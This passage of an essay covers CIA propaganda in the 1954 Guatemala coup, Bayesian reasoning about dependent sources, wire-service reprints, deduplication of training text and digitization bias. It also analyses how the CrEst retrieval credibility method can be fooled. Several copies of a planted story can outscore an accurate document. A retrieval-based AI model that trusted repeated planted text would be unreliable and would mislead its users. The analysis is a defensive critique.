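Officials also influenced the wording of press reports. Peurifoy reported in a cable of 23 June that American correspondents in Guatemala City had "agreed to drop words such as 'invasion'". Frye, writing elsewhere, used the word that day. A search for the keyword "invasion" may therefore miss some dispatches from the reporters closest to the events.

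Foreign newspapers were much blunter. US information officers in Germany, Japan and the Middle East reported that the local press universally assumed American complicity, and even Iran's state press, which had no sympathy for Árbenz, treated it as certain. Stephen Streeter's survey of the historical debate, from History Cooperative, gives a similar picture for Latin America. By 1956, a well-known Mexican bookshop had sold thousands of books by Árbenz's supporters but only five copies of the leading tract from the other side.

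United Fruit's publicist, Edward Bernays, had worked for years to convince American editors that Árbenz was a communist. Day doubts that one publicist could have misled so many reputable journalists, and gives more weight to the Cold War climate, in which reporters shared the government's assumptions. That seems right, and would explain why the coverage stayed friendly after the coup, when the facts were easier to get. Castillo Armas won a rigged plebiscite with over 99 percent of the vote, and *Time* commented in its 4 October issue that he "could have won a free and secret ballot just as easily".

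### The removal of Sydney Gruson

Gruson was not sympathetic to Árbenz. The Guatemalan government expelled him after his reports on the January accusation, and in March he praised Dulles's diplomacy at a conference of American states in Caracas. After the *Alfhem* arrived, Árbenz let him back in. On 21 May Gruson wrote that Washington's outcry over the arms "appears to have boomeranged" and had united Guatemalans behind their government.

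CIA officers complained that Sydney Gruson, a *New York Times* correspondent, was now repeating the Guatemalan foreign minister's statements. They searched the agency's files and found that two years earlier he had been to parties in Mexico City that Czechoslovak diplomats also attended. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director and the secretary of state's brother, passed this information to Arthur Hays Sulzberger, the paper's publisher. Sulzberger reassigned Gruson, and during the fighting the paper's stories came from Mexico City.

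The White House was also displeased with Gruson. At a meeting with Eisenhower on 27 May, John Foster Dulles called him "a very dangerous character". Eisenhower replied that he often found the *Times* the most untrustworthy newspaper in the country on matters he knew personally. *U.S. Tells of '54 Guatemala Invasion* (Gwertzman, 1984) reported this exchange in the *Times* when the State Department published the minutes. By then Gruson was vice chairman of the company that owned the paper, and he confirmed that the Dulles brothers had kept him out of Guatemala during the invasion.

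Dulles's motive is less clear. Harrison Salisbury, a historian of the *Times*, alleged that Allen Dulles had deceived Sulzberger because Gruson was too good a reporter and might have exposed the operation. Cullather found no sign of this worry in the files. The officers feared instead that Gruson would report Guatemala's version of events during the UN debate. Dulles said that he had only passed on information and that the decision was Sulzberger's. Even if that is true, a director of central intelligence who brings a publisher a file on one of his reporters is in effect asking him to act on it.

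### Radio, planted arms and forged clippings

On 1 May 1954 a new CIA short-wave station, the Voice of Liberation, announced that it was broadcasting from "deep in the jungle". Its staff, four Guatemalan men and two women, were recording in Miami, and couriers flew the tapes to a transmitter outside Guatemala. Later they broadcast live from a dairy farm. The station mixed popular songs with threats to officials and appeals to soldiers. Luckily for the CIA, the government's station went off the air in mid-May for three weeks to install a new antenna, which left the Voice of Liberation with almost no competition during the most important weeks.

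The station was covert propaganda, but some of what it broadcast was true. The CIA wanted to turn the army against Árbenz, so the station spread a rumour that the Czech arms were for workers' and peasants' militias rather than the army. Árbenz and the PGT had in fact planned to divert some of the arms to workers' militias.

Other schemes were entirely invented. On 19 February the CIA's team planted Soviet-made weapons on the coast of Nicaragua for fishermen to "discover" some weeks later. The story included a Soviet submarine. On 7 May Nicaragua's dictator, Anastasio Somoza, told reporters that someone had photographed the submarine but that no prints or negatives were available. The Guatemalan press gave the discovery little or no space, so this fabrication received less newspaper coverage than many true stories did.

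The CIA also supplied a group of anti-communist students with material to hand out. The students sent Árbenz fake notices of his funeral. CIA officers devised mailings from a non-existent "Organization of the Militant Godless", supposedly led by members of the PGT. One of their favourite methods was to fake clippings from newspapers and communist publications. Such a clipping would be very hard to detect in an archive today because it names a publication and looks like print from the period. A cataloguer would have to find the original issue to learn that the article was never in it.

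Field officers admitted in their reports that they were using the students as bait. They wanted the government to suppress the group so that they could point to the suppression. The government's repression in June was much worse. Árbenz suspended civil liberties on 8 June, and police arrested 480 people in two weeks and tortured many of them. In its last days the regime killed about 75 detainees. The propaganda phrase "typical Communist butchery", which *Time* printed on 12 July, referred to real killings.

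### The search for proof of Soviet control

After the coup, the CIA began a project, code-named PBHISTORY, to find evidence for the US government's claims. Frank Wisner, who oversaw PBSUCCESS from Washington, ordered a "snatch job on documents while the melon was freshly burst open". He hoped the papers would prove that the regime had been communist and help trace Soviet connections throughout Latin America.

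The team reached Guatemala City on 4 July and found that soldiers and looters had already been through the party and government offices. Papers lay in heaps on the floors, and one officer bought secret police files from a small boy. With the help of the army and the new junta, the team gathered 150,000 documents.

The CIA's *Documents Obtained in a Brief, Preliminary Sampling of the Documentary Evidence* (1956), a secret brochure for US officials, presents 23 items from the haul. Several come from Árbenz's personal effects, including a 1952 report by José Manuel Fortuny, the PGT's leader, inscribed to the president "with the deep-felt affection of his friend", and two essays by Mao Zedong, specially bound with "ARBENZ" in gold on the cover. The activist Matilde Elena López gave him the essays for Christmas in 1953, two years after giving Mrs Árbenz a biography of Stalin. The items also include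 a typed copy of China's land reform law and a note on hammer-and-sickle stationery that came with a souvenir of the Soviet Union.

None of the 23 documents is an order from Moscow, or even a letter from a Soviet official. This absence is significant because the compilers wanted such a document and would surely have put it first. It isn't conclusive, since they had sampled only a small part of the collection and others had gone through the offices before them. David Atlee Phillips, who ran the CIA's radio station, nonetheless claimed in his memoirs that the documents revealed a Soviet programme to establish a base in the hemisphere. The brochure shows that Árbenz had communist friends who gave him books, but nothing in it supports Phillips's claim.

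### Three releases of the official record

The State Department publishes a documentary history of American diplomacy, *Foreign Relations of the United States*. Its volume on Latin America in 1952-54 is dated 1983 but came out on 3 January 1984, after a six-year delay over declassification. Gwertzman reported that it omitted all material on the covert role of the CIA and the Defense Department. But it printed some CIA analyses, National Security Council memoranda and the minutes on Gruson. The closest it came to the operation was a diary entry by Eisenhower's press secretary, James Hagerty, for 18 June 1954. Allen Dulles had telephoned to tell him to expect an anti-communist uprising in Guatemala, and Hagerty added, "Officially, we don't know anything about it."

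By then the operation was publicly known. Eisenhower had mentioned in his memoirs that he sent aircraft to the rebels, and two well-researched books from 1982, *Bitter Fruit* by the journalists Stephen Schlesinger and Stephen Kinzer and *The CIA in Guatemala* by Richard Immerman, had described the coup at length. Publicly available sources therefore contained more about the coup than the government's own documentary history did.

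The volume's editors did warn in their introduction that declassification rules had prevented them from documenting the "widening web" of American relationships in the region, and they referred researchers to the Pentagon and the CIA. A State Department official told Gwertzman that both would refuse to help. The warning also covered the region as a whole and did not tell readers that the Guatemalan documents left out the covert operation, the main event. The historian who compiled them had inserted references to the operation, but the declassification reviewers rejected these. The department's historians acknowledged this twenty years later in the preface to the U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952-1954. Guatemala* (2003), where they wrote that their office had published "an incomplete and distorted history" of Guatemala without a disclaimer. Criticism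 of the volume helped bring about a 1991 law that requires the series to be thorough, accurate and reliable.

The next release came from the CIA itself. The agency hired Cullather in July 1992, during a brief campaign for openness, and gave him access to more than 180,000 pages on the operation. He would have had to read over 500 pages a day to finish them all within a year. He set aside the financial records and the radio scripts, about a third of the total, and finished in July 1993. The CIA printed several thousand copies for internal use and classified them secret.

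In May 1997 the agency released a redacted version of the study and about 1,400 pages of documents, less than 1 percent of the collection. Some of the redactions covered quotations from books that anyone could buy. The documents included a manual on assassination and lists of Guatemalans to "eliminate", with every name removed. Cullather had not come across the manual or the lists in his year with the files. He thinks he overlooked them, which is plausible given that there were 180,000 pages. He has also written that he never meant the study to serve as an official version.

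The 2003 State Department volume finally documents the operation. It prints 287 documents, 190 of them with minor cuts, mostly of names and places. The reviewers cut a paragraph or more from nine others and withheld two entirely. The volume's index has entries for the radio station, the arms planted in Nicaragua, PBHISTORY and plans for assassination.

The volume supplements the 1983 one rather than replacing it. The department also put the earlier Guatemalan documents on its website, and it advises readers to use the two together. But a search can easily lead to the earlier set alone. Both belong to the same official series, and the admission that the first was distorted is in the preface to the second. A program that ranks sources by the authority of their publisher would rank the two equally.

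### Four claims about the coup

| Claim | Who issued it | Main evidence | Where historians stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guatemalans rose against Árbenz without US direction | The State Department and Castillo Armas's supporters | CIA files on the rebels' training, aircraft and defeats | False |
| Moscow controlled Guatemala | US officials, followed by most of the American press | No Soviet orders among the papers the CIA selected; PGT leaders' accounts of Moscow's indifference | False |
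| Árbenz was close to Guatemala's communists | US officials, as part of the claim about Moscow | Gleijeses's interviews; gifts among Árbenz's belongings | True, though he was not a party member as president |
| Árbenz "lost his nerve" because of radio propaganda and air attacks | CIA officers | The army's ultimatum and its officers' earlier complaints | False: the army forced him out |

Assistant Secretary of State Henry Holland said after the coup that "the people of Guatemala rose and dispersed the little group of traitors". In 1990 the historian Frederick Marks tried to revive this view, describing a massive influx of volunteers and a rebel army with 22,000 rockets. Cullather found no record of the rockets. Volunteers did join Castillo Armas, and his main force grew to about 1,200, but only in places where they were not under fire. Around Zacapa, where the army was a constant threat, rebel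 numbers fell from 180 to 30 in six days.

Whether Árbenz would have lasted without PBSUCCESS is still an open question. In a survey for History Cooperative, Streeter concludes that Castillo Armas could not have won without the CIA, but that Árbenz would probably have fallen anyway, because officers who disliked the land reform had begun to plot in early 1954. The second conclusion is hard to test because those officers were already under US pressure by then, from an arms embargo that was hurting the army.

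The best evidence for Soviet involvement is the arms deal. Fortuny negotiated it in Prague, and when the Czechs kept him waiting, he assumed they were consulting Moscow. But they made Guatemala pay nearly five million dollars in advance for old German weapons, and a great power doesn't usually arm a client it controls on those terms. PGT leaders told the historian Piero Gleijeses that they had badly wanted Soviet advice and aid, but that the Soviets weren't interested.

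Gleijeses's *Shattered Hope* (1991) also changed the picture of Árbenz. Gleijeses interviewed Árbenz's widow and senior members of the communist PGT and found that Árbenz had come to share much of the communists' outlook, which was partly why he carried out the land reform. Critics of the coup had long described him as a nationalist whom Washington mistook for a communist, and Immerman called him a "middle-class reformer". The PGT supported giving land to individual peasants because it believed that Guatemala was still feudal and had to pass through capitalism before it could reach socialism. Fortuny told Gleijeses that the local committees running the reform would lay "the groundwork for the eventual radicalization of the peasantry". US intelligence had predicted much the same in a May 1953 estimate.

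The witnesses were recalling events from decades earlier and had their own loyalties. But Árbenz's defenders had always insisted that he was no communist, so his widow and friends had little to gain by falsely saying he was one. The inscribed books in the CIA's brochure also fit their account, although a gift is better evidence of the giver's beliefs than the recipient's. American officials in 1954 were therefore largely right about Árbenz's sympathies, though they were wrong about Moscow.

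Many critics argued that United Fruit was behind the coup, an explanation that also needed correcting. *Bitter Fruit* called the company's role decisive. Streeter considers the claim that United Fruit masterminded the coup untenable, because the declassified files contain so little evidence of its influence and because the administration let an antitrust suit against the company go ahead as soon as the coup was over. Fortuny agreed, saying, "They would have overthrown us even if we had grown no bananas."

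The story that Árbenz lost his nerve came from inside the CIA. Richard Bissell, a senior official in the operation, and others close to it believed that air raids and radio broadcasts had broken him. Phillips credited his own radio station, writing that there was "unrest everywhere" within a week of its first broadcast. The CIA's office in Guatemala City reported at the time that the sensation caused by the broadcasts soon wore off. Cullather calls the story an agency legend that arose because nobody at the CIA found out what had happened at Zacapa or asked the captured Guatemalan officers afterwards. In its final days the operation had only broadcasts and bombs left, so its officers assumed these had worked.

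Cullather also argues that the army's ultimatum came before the all-out air attacks. His dates make this less certain, since the order to attack military targets went out by 23 June and Árbenz heard from the army on the 25th. The officers' stated reason is stronger evidence. They told Árbenz's envoy that the Americans were threatening Guatemala "just because of you and your Communist friends". They had raised the same worry before the invasion, when the army's general staff sent Árbenz a list of officers' questions on 5 June, including whether his policies really needed the Communist Party. The list was among the papers that PBHISTORY collected and is in the CIA's brochure, so the agency had a good clue to the real cause. American intimidation did matter, but it affected the army far more than the president.

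Cullather's account of what happened at Zacapa relied mainly on Gleijeses, who had never seen the CIA's files. Cullather could not have used those files to correct the legend, because the people who wrote them believed it. The CIA had also done so little historical research of its own that its training course taught the operation from published work. Cullather later learned that the article assigned to trainees was based on disinformation the CIA had spread in 1954.

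## Why many reports of one claim may be a single piece of evidence

Ten newspapers that carry the same claim are better evidence than one only if they had separate ways of finding out whether it was true. In October 1965 *Angkatan Bersendjata* and *Berita Yudha* both printed the story of the gouged eyes, but these were common-origin reports, meaning that they derived from one source, in this case the armed forces' information service. The second paper therefore gave readers almost no further reason to believe the story.

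### Independence and Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a report should change someone's confidence in a claim. For a claim H and a report E, its odds form is

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)].

The first bracket is the prior odds, or how much more likely the claim was to be true than false before the report came in. The second is the likelihood ratio, or how much more likely the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

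Suppose that a claim has prior odds of 1 to 4, or a probability of 20%. Each of ten newspapers would print it with a probability of 60% if it were true and 20% if it were false, so each report has a likelihood ratio of 3. All ten print it. The right conclusion depends on how they came to do so:

| How the ten reports arose | Combined likelihood ratio | Final odds | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
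| Ten papers investigated separately | 3¹⁰ = 59,049 | 59,049 to 4 | 99.99% |
| One paper investigated and nine copied it | 3 | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| A controlled press would have printed the claim either way | 1 | 1 to 4 | 20% |

Multiplying by three for every report is legitimate only if the reports are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, learning that one paper printed it doesn't change the chance that another did. Two sources are dependent when they agree more than their accuracy explains. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains why agreement alone is a poor test of this. Two people who are each right five times in six will agree at least two-thirds of the time because they are both usually right.

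Readers seldom know whether the papers copied, and even a small chance of copying can greatly weaken the evidence. If there is a 10% chance that nine of the same ten papers copied the tenth, the probability of the claim falls from 99.99% to about 45%. Ten separate papers would all print a true claim only about six times in a thousand, and a false one about once in ten million, so their agreement suggests copying. The size of the drop depends on the printing rates. If the papers printed 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, their agreement would suggest copying less strongly, and the probability would fall only to 77%.

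### Do the numbers count?

Philosophers have argued about this with experts in place of newspapers. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks what a layperson should conclude when more experts support one side than the other, and imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If X is the guru's belief in H and Y is a follower's, their combined likelihood ratio splits in two:

P(X, Y | H) / P(X, Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)].

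A blind follower agrees with the guru whether or not H is true, so both probabilities in the last bracket are 1 and the bracket drops out. The follower's report therefore adds no evidence to the guru's, even though the follower is exactly as reliable.

A follower who repeats only 80%, or even 40%, of what a guru believes still adds no evidence if that rate is the same for true and false beliefs. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". An editor who prints most of what a ministry sends, and drops the rest for lack of space, is also a non-discriminating reflector.

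A second source adds evidence if it is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. It might have seen the event itself, or it might have checked the first source's reasons for faults, as an editor does by calling the hospital before reprinting a story. Even weak checks can add up. Suppose each of the nine copying editors would reprint 90% of true stories and 60% of false ones. Each reprint then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1.5, and the ten reports together raise its probability to 97%. This holds only if the editors check separately. If all nine call the same press officer and get the same answer, their calls count as one check, and the probability is 53%.

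*When experts disagree* (Coady, 2007) rejects Goldman's principle and gives a qualified defence of siding with the majority of experts. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas* (Alves and Posselt) illustrates his argument with a weather forecaster. People who repeat her forecasts may know nothing about the weather and still be good judges of forecasters. Their trust is then evidence that she is reliable, even if they never question a particular forecast. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds this persuasive for climate science, reasoning that even if most climate scientists relied on a few colleagues, they would be well placed to know which colleagues to trust.

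Barnett answers a similar argument from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey about students in an exam. Lackey argues that when a student copies a classmate's answer, his agreement counts for something, because he may have double-checked the answer or at least satisfied himself that the classmate is good at logic. Barnett accepts this but denies that it refutes the principle. He holds that one opinion depends completely on another only if we could have been certain in advance that they would match. A student who catches half of his classmate's mistakes might have disagreed, so his agreement is informative. If the classmate is right five times in six and the student never changes a correct answer, his agreement raises the probability that their answer is correct from 83% to 91%. If we already know that the student has vetted his classmate, the vetting is our evidence, and it would be just as strong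 if he had missed the exam.

Barnett seems to have the stronger argument, and his account fits newspapers well. An editor who subscribes to a news agency has judged that the agency is generally reliable. That judgement is some evidence that the agency's stories are true, but it applies equally to every story the agency sends, so it does not help identify the rare one that a government planted.

A story's popularity is even weaker evidence when it spreads because it suits its audience. Alexandra accepts Coady's argument about experts but not its extension to rumours. Workplace rumours tend to be accurate, and become more so as they circulate, because the people involved have a stake in the truth and some means of checking it. The medieval blood libel, the accusation that Jews murdered Christian children, spread widely among people who were already hostile to Jews, and its spread was no reason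 to believe it. Jakarta's newspaper readers in late 1965 had a stake in the truth but very few means of checking it.

In another of Barnett's cases, millions of people determine the sex of a chick by one method, which is right 90% of the time, while one person uses a different method that is equally good. If nobody ever misapplies a method, the millions together provide no more evidence than the one person, even if they have never met. Foreign correspondents who each depended on the same British ambassador for news of Indonesia were in much the same position, however little they read one another's reports.

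In the other case, a student rolls a die. If it shows a six, he writes the opposite of his neighbour's answer, and otherwise he copies it. We can't predict his answer with certainty, and he is right more often than not. But once we know the neighbour's answer, we learn only about the die from his. So random differences between two texts are not evidence that they are independent. Such differences can come from a scanning error or from an editor cutting a paragraph to fit the page, and neither depends on whether the story is true.

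*The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) distinguishes sources that share evidence, sources that confer, and sources with a common background. Experiments have found that people overlook the redundancy when sources share evidence, though they seem to judge common backgrounds better. A common background can matter even among people who make up their own minds. *The Value of Independence between Experts* (Wright, 2024) separates deciding autonomously from having different perspectives. The American reporters who covered Guatemala in 1954 had more autonomy than variety of perspective.

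Dependent evidence can still be useful. Pilditch and colleagues point out that repeated readings from one instrument, if they agree, can show that it produces more than noise, and this is sometimes worth more than a reading from a second instrument. They also argue that the standard Bayesian tools cannot, even in principle, represent sources who keep talking to one another across a social network. Exact figures like those in the table are therefore available only for simple cases, and the Cold War press was too complex for them.

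### How one report becomes many

News agencies routinely supplied the same story to many newspapers. Local American papers could not afford correspondents around the world, so they bought stories from wire services such as the Associated Press and United Press. According to *A Massive Scale Semantic Similarity Dataset of Historical English* (Silcock and Dell, 2023), about half of the articles in local papers came from wire services.

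For *Newswire*, Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2024) transcribed 138 million front-page articles published in American local papers between 1878 and 1977, and grouped those that came from the same wire story. They kept only stories with more than three copies, because smaller groups were usually duplicate scans of one newspaper. This left 2.7 million wire stories, which were printed 32 million times in total. Each was printed about twelve times on average, and some over a hundred times. These printings made up nearly a quarter of the front-page articles. The true number of reprints must be higher, since the dataset leaves out inside pages and newspapers that no longer survive.

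About 27% of the wire stories have a Washington dateline, compared with 5% each for New York and London. A dateline shows where a story was written, not who supplied the information, so these figures don't measure government influence. But with so many stories written there, an official who misled a few agency reporters in Washington could reach front pages across the country. The papers mention President Eisenhower more than anyone else, in 9,530 different stories that ran an average of 34 times each.

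The copies often looked like separate stories because local editors wrote their own headlines. Silcock and Dell's HEADLINES dataset contains 34.9 million headlines for 6.0 million stories, mostly from wires, between 1920 and 1989, or almost six per story. The dataset shows how much editors' descriptions of the same text varied, but it can't show how often they chose the same words, because Silcock and Dell discarded pairs of nearly identical headlines. Someone scanning a list of search results could easily mistake six such headlines for the work of six reporters.

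Editors also shortened the articles. Silcock and Dell print two versions of a story about Eisenhower's plans to address the United Nations on its tenth anniversary, both attributed to unnamed "informed sources". One newspaper also reported that there was no information on whether the Soviet and Western ministers had held serious discussions the night before. The other, under the headline "Big Four Ministers To Meet Tonight In San Francisco", left out that caveat, and its shorter version adds no evidence to the longer one.

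Syndicates sold columns, comics and serialized fiction in the same way. Silcock and colleagues removed this material to keep their dataset to news, so *Newswire* doesn't show how widely a single columnist's opinion spread.

Planted stories can spread through the same channels and return to the country that planted them. Stories that Britain planted about Indonesia appeared on the BBC, and CIA disinformation about Guatemala turned up in the agency's own training course. Such a story would have looked like outside confirmation to an official who did not know about the operation.

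Reference works can also make one report look like several. An encyclopedia entry may cite three newspapers that all printed the same agency dispatch. If a later newspaper article takes the claim from the encyclopedia, the next edition can cite that article as a fourth source. This can happen even when every writer is honest and cites sources accurately.

Shared detail is one of the better clues to a common origin. *From Unreliable Sources*, an essay on how intelligence services should treat informants, gives the example of two people who each guess a seven-digit code and give the same number. The chance of a random match is one in ten million, so either the number is right or both people took it from another source, such as a taxi company's advertisement. Similarly, the Jakarta papers couldn't have given the same details of Mrs Djamilah's confession by coincidence, but they could have taken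 them from the army's handout.

*From Unreliable Sources* recommends tracing each report back through everyone who passed it on and multiplying their reliabilities. If one source preserves 50% of the information and a second preserves 90% of what the first reported, 45% remains. The essay defines sources as independent when no information passes between them. Two newspapers that never read each other but took copy from the same ministry would meet that definition if it were applied only to the last link in the chain. Each report therefore has to be traced to its origin, but in covert propaganda someone has hidden that origin.

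### What deduplication removes

Developers usually deduplicate training text, which means they delete repeated documents. This saves computing time and makes a model less likely to reproduce, word for word, passages that would otherwise appear many times in its training text. The usual method is to break each document into short runs of words and look for documents that share many of them. For very large collections, locality-sensitive hashing finds likely matches without comparing every pair.

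Old newspapers are hard to deduplicate because editors cut the articles and OCR garbled them. Silcock and colleagues trained a neural model on nearly 123,000 pairs of articles matched by hand, to give versions of the same wire story similar numerical representations. Their model scored 91.5 and locality-sensitive hashing scored 73.7 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect agreement with groupings made by hand. A developer who relies on hashing will leave in more of the shortened and garbled copies.

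Removing every reprint would still leave most other reports that share an origin. Silcock and colleagues deliberately trained their model to treat later updates, and different wire services' stories about one event, as distinct stories. That is right for reconstructing what the wires sent, but if the Associated Press and United Press both wrote up the same false briefing, both stories would remain. A columnist's paraphrase, a textbook's summary and a memoir that repeats the claim from memory would also remain.

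Deleting all but one of the texts with the same meaning would be worse. Two travellers who separately saw the dead in a Balinese village might write very similar accounts, and a program that kept only one would discard real confirmation. We can't determine from the wording which texts are independent, because that depends on how the writers learned what they wrote.

Deduplication also requires choosing which copy to keep. *Newswire* keeps a version with the most common number of paragraphs and the fewest garbled words. This is a sensible way to get clean text, but it could discard a longer version that named the official behind the story. The dataset lists the papers that ran each article, so a historian can still see how far it spread. A model trained on the text alone would lack that information, along with any attribution that was discarded.

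### Scoring documents by agreement

Similar problems arise when a system retrieves documents to answer a question, because some will be wrong and nobody has time to rate them all by hand. *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates each document's credibility from how well it agrees with the others. The method turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It then assumes that an unseen true document lies near most of the retrieved ones.

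Let eᵢ be document i's expected squared distance from the true document, and dᵢⱼ the expected squared distance between documents i and j. CrEst assumes that

dᵢⱼ = eᵢ + eⱼ.

Three documents give three such equations, which have the solution

e₁ = ½(d₁₂ + d₁₃ − d₂₃),

and likewise for the other two. A document's credibility is 1/eᵢ, so a smaller estimated error means a higher score. The system can pass the scores to the language model as labels such as "low" or "high" credibility, or use them to change how much attention the model pays to each document.

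This often helped in tests with three fairly small models and five sets of questions. Adding the scores as labels raised accuracy on PopQA, a set of factual questions, from 60.3% to 63.5% for Mistral 7B and from 48.8% to 70.3% for Gemma 7B. But on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents, the same version lowered Gemma's accuracy from 26.6% to 22.6%.

The first equation fails for copied propaganda because errors add up in that way only if they are unrelated. Two copies of a false report have the same error, so the distance between them is zero however wrong they are. If an accurate document is at a distance of 1 from each copy, the formula gives the copies an error of ½(0 + 1 − 1) = 0, which makes their credibility infinite, and gives the accurate document an error of 1. Paraphrasing changes the result only slightly. With a distance of 0.1 between the two false reports,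 each has a credibility of 20, while the accurate document has a credibility of about 1. If the false reports were two Jakarta newspapers and the accurate document was the autopsy report, CrEst would lead the model to trust the newspapers over the autopsy report.

Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when more than half of the retrieved documents are unreliable, but they consider this rare. That assumption is much less safe for a newspaper archive from a country where the army had closed the opposing papers, though it may hold for ordinary web searches. Most of their tests used five documents per question, so three reprints of one unreliable story would form a majority, and the average story in *Newswire* has twelve.

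Another test of CrEst replaced the correct answer with another word of the same category in 20% to 80% of the documents that contained it. CrEst's estimates became less reliable as the errors increased, but it held up better than a rival method that asks the model to reason about each document. If the substituted words differed between documents, the false documents would have contradicted one another as well as the correct ones. Copies of a planted story agree with one another, so they would probably be harder for CrEst to handle.

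Embeddings are also an imperfect measure of agreement. When Silcock and Dell searched modern collections for the text closest to the headline "British Cruiser Reported Sunk", one of the best matches was a tweet reading "That's It, Britain is Sunk". A refutation shares much of its vocabulary with the claim it refutes, so a system could wrongly treat the two as agreeing.

*From Unreliable Sources* calls it a fallacy to infer that sources are reliable because they agree, and warns that adversaries exploit this inference by producing many consistent falsehoods. That is too strong as a general rule, because agreement is a reason to trust each source more when the sources are independent. CrEst's results on ordinary questions suggest that the inference is often useful. But it requires information about the sources' origins that the text may not contain. Grouping reprints before comparing documents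 would keep one wire story from counting as five reports, but a planted story that two agencies had written up separately would still count as two.

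## What gets digitized, released and used as training text

Before a newspaper page can become training text, someone has to print it, keep it, scan it, turn the image into text, establish that the text is legal to use, and pick it for a training collection. An official must also agree to release a secret government paper. People make these choices for different reasons, and every choice excludes some voices. One side of a dispute can therefore dominate a collection before any program compares the documents in it.

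| Step | Who decides | What tends to drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Printing | Governments, owners and editors | Banned newspapers; people whom no reporter interviewed |
| Keeping | Libraries, archives and government offices | Short-lived papers; files that nobody thought worth saving |
| Declassifying | Largely the agencies that wrote the papers | Operations and names that are still secret |
| Scanning | Libraries and their commercial partners | Minor titles; early editions |
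| Transcribing | Engineers | Badly printed pages; small languages |
| Clearing copyright | Legislators, publishers and dataset makers | Most large newspapers after 1930 |
| Choosing for training | AI developers | Text that their filters rate as poor |

### Printing, keeping and declassifying

Later steps such as digitization cannot recover what was never printed. After the Indonesian army suppressed the left-wing papers, they could publish nothing about the killings for libraries to collect. Women whom soldiers abused in October 1965 told a national commission about it decades later, so even a complete set of Jakarta newspapers from 1965 would contain the accusation against them without their response.

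Survival is often a matter of luck, as it was for the autopsy reports on the Indonesian generals and the Aceh commander's annual report.

When records are secret, the agency that ran an operation usually has a lot of control over what the public learns about it. The CIA took 43 years to make its first, small release of papers on Guatemala, and during that time anyone could quote the planted stories. Agencies can also release what suits them, as the CIA did with its 1968 study of the Indonesian coup.

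A partial release is weak evidence that something did not happen, because the most sensitive papers are the most likely to stay closed. The released files on Indonesia, for example, can't rule out British or American involvement in the plot of 1965. A retrieval system that searches such files has the same limitation, and its users may never learn that closed files exist.

### Which newspapers get scanned

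The best measurements of this step come from Britain. In *Whose news?* (2025), Beelen, Lawrence and colleagues studied the British Newspaper Archive, a commercial site that holds more than 92 million pages, mostly from the British Library. They compared it with Mitchell's *Newspaper Press Directory*, a trade guide for Victorian advertisers that listed each paper's price, district and declared politics. They first tried this comparison, which they call an "environmental scan", on a smaller collection in *Bias and representativeness in digitized newspaper collections* (2022).

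By 2021 the archive contained about 20% of the newspaper titles once in print. The share fell almost continuously from about 1860, because the press grew faster than the digitized sample. Liberal papers' share of the archive was roughly ten percentage points higher than their share of the press. Conservative papers were also over-represented, but by less. Neutral and Independent papers were under-represented, generally by about five points.

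To put a single number on such differences, Beelen and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let p be the mix of political labels in the archive, q the mix that a representative archive would have, and m the average of the two. Then

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ).

The divergence is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no label in common. For an archive that is 10% Liberal and 90% Conservative, it is about 0.15 if a representative archive would be split equally. If the press itself was 10% Liberal and 90% Conservative, the divergence is 0 and the same archive counts as unbiased.

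The choice of q therefore matters more than the arithmetic. Beelen and colleagues try three versions: a mix proportional to what was printed, an equal mix, and a compromise that gives small groups extra weight. They point out that an archive with no Radical papers could pass the proportional test because so few existed. The problem would be far worse for Jakarta in late 1965, where a perfectly proportional sample of the press would consist almost entirely of the army's version of events.

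Mitchell's directory is itself incomplete. Living with Machines, in *Digitising newspapers press directories to understand the landscape of historical newspapers*, warns that short-lived papers and those that supported votes for women were especially unlikely to get an entry. (Living with Machines is the research project that digitized the directories.)

Some of the imbalance comes from decisions that looked sensible at the time. For one early British project, a panel chose 48 titles. According to *UK Newspaper Data*, it wanted to cover every region and the whole nineteenth century, with complete runs of each title. In practice, it picked a significant regional or city paper from many candidates. To save space for more content, the project scanned only the last edition of each day. A story that an editor ran in the morning and dropped by the evening would be missing, which makes it harder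 to trace how a false report spread.

Later phases had different partners and focused more on non-party papers. Beelen and colleagues note that libraries' agreements can let private companies choose what to scan, by criteria unknown to outsiders but probably commercial. The balance of the archive has therefore shifted over the years, so a measurement made on one version may not hold for the next.

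What gets scanned also affects what historians write. In *Illusionary Order*, Milligan (2013) counted mentions of newspapers in Canadian history dissertations from 1997 to 2010. The *Toronto Star* and the *Globe and Mail* were searchable online by 2002. Sixty-seven dissertations mentioned the *Star* 74 times in 1998, and 69 mentioned it 753 times in 2010. Mentions of the *Montreal Gazette*, which had no comparable database, rose only from 136 to 162, and those of the defunct *Toronto Telegram* fell from 31 to 19.

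Part of the rise came from new users, as the share of dissertations that mentioned the *Star* at least once went from 18.5% in 1997–2002 to 33% in 2005–2010. But most of the rise came from people who cited the paper far more heavily than their predecessors had, sometimes for events in towns with their own newspapers. The dissertations' broad subjects did not clearly change. Milligan acknowledges that cuts to archive services and pressure to finish degrees quickly may also have pushed students online, but the contrast between the papers is too large for those pressures alone to explain.

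Language models are trained on histories as well as newspapers. If historians mostly cite the newspapers that are easy to search, those newspapers' view of events enters the training text through both.

Putnam (2016), in *The Transnational and the Text-Searchable*, observes that full-text search on the web "decouples data from place". Research across borders is now much easier, because a historian can look up Guatemala in newspapers from several countries without going to any of them. But a researcher who travels to an archive in Guatemala City can also see material on the shelves that has never been scanned, which search results don't show.

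### What OCR errors remove

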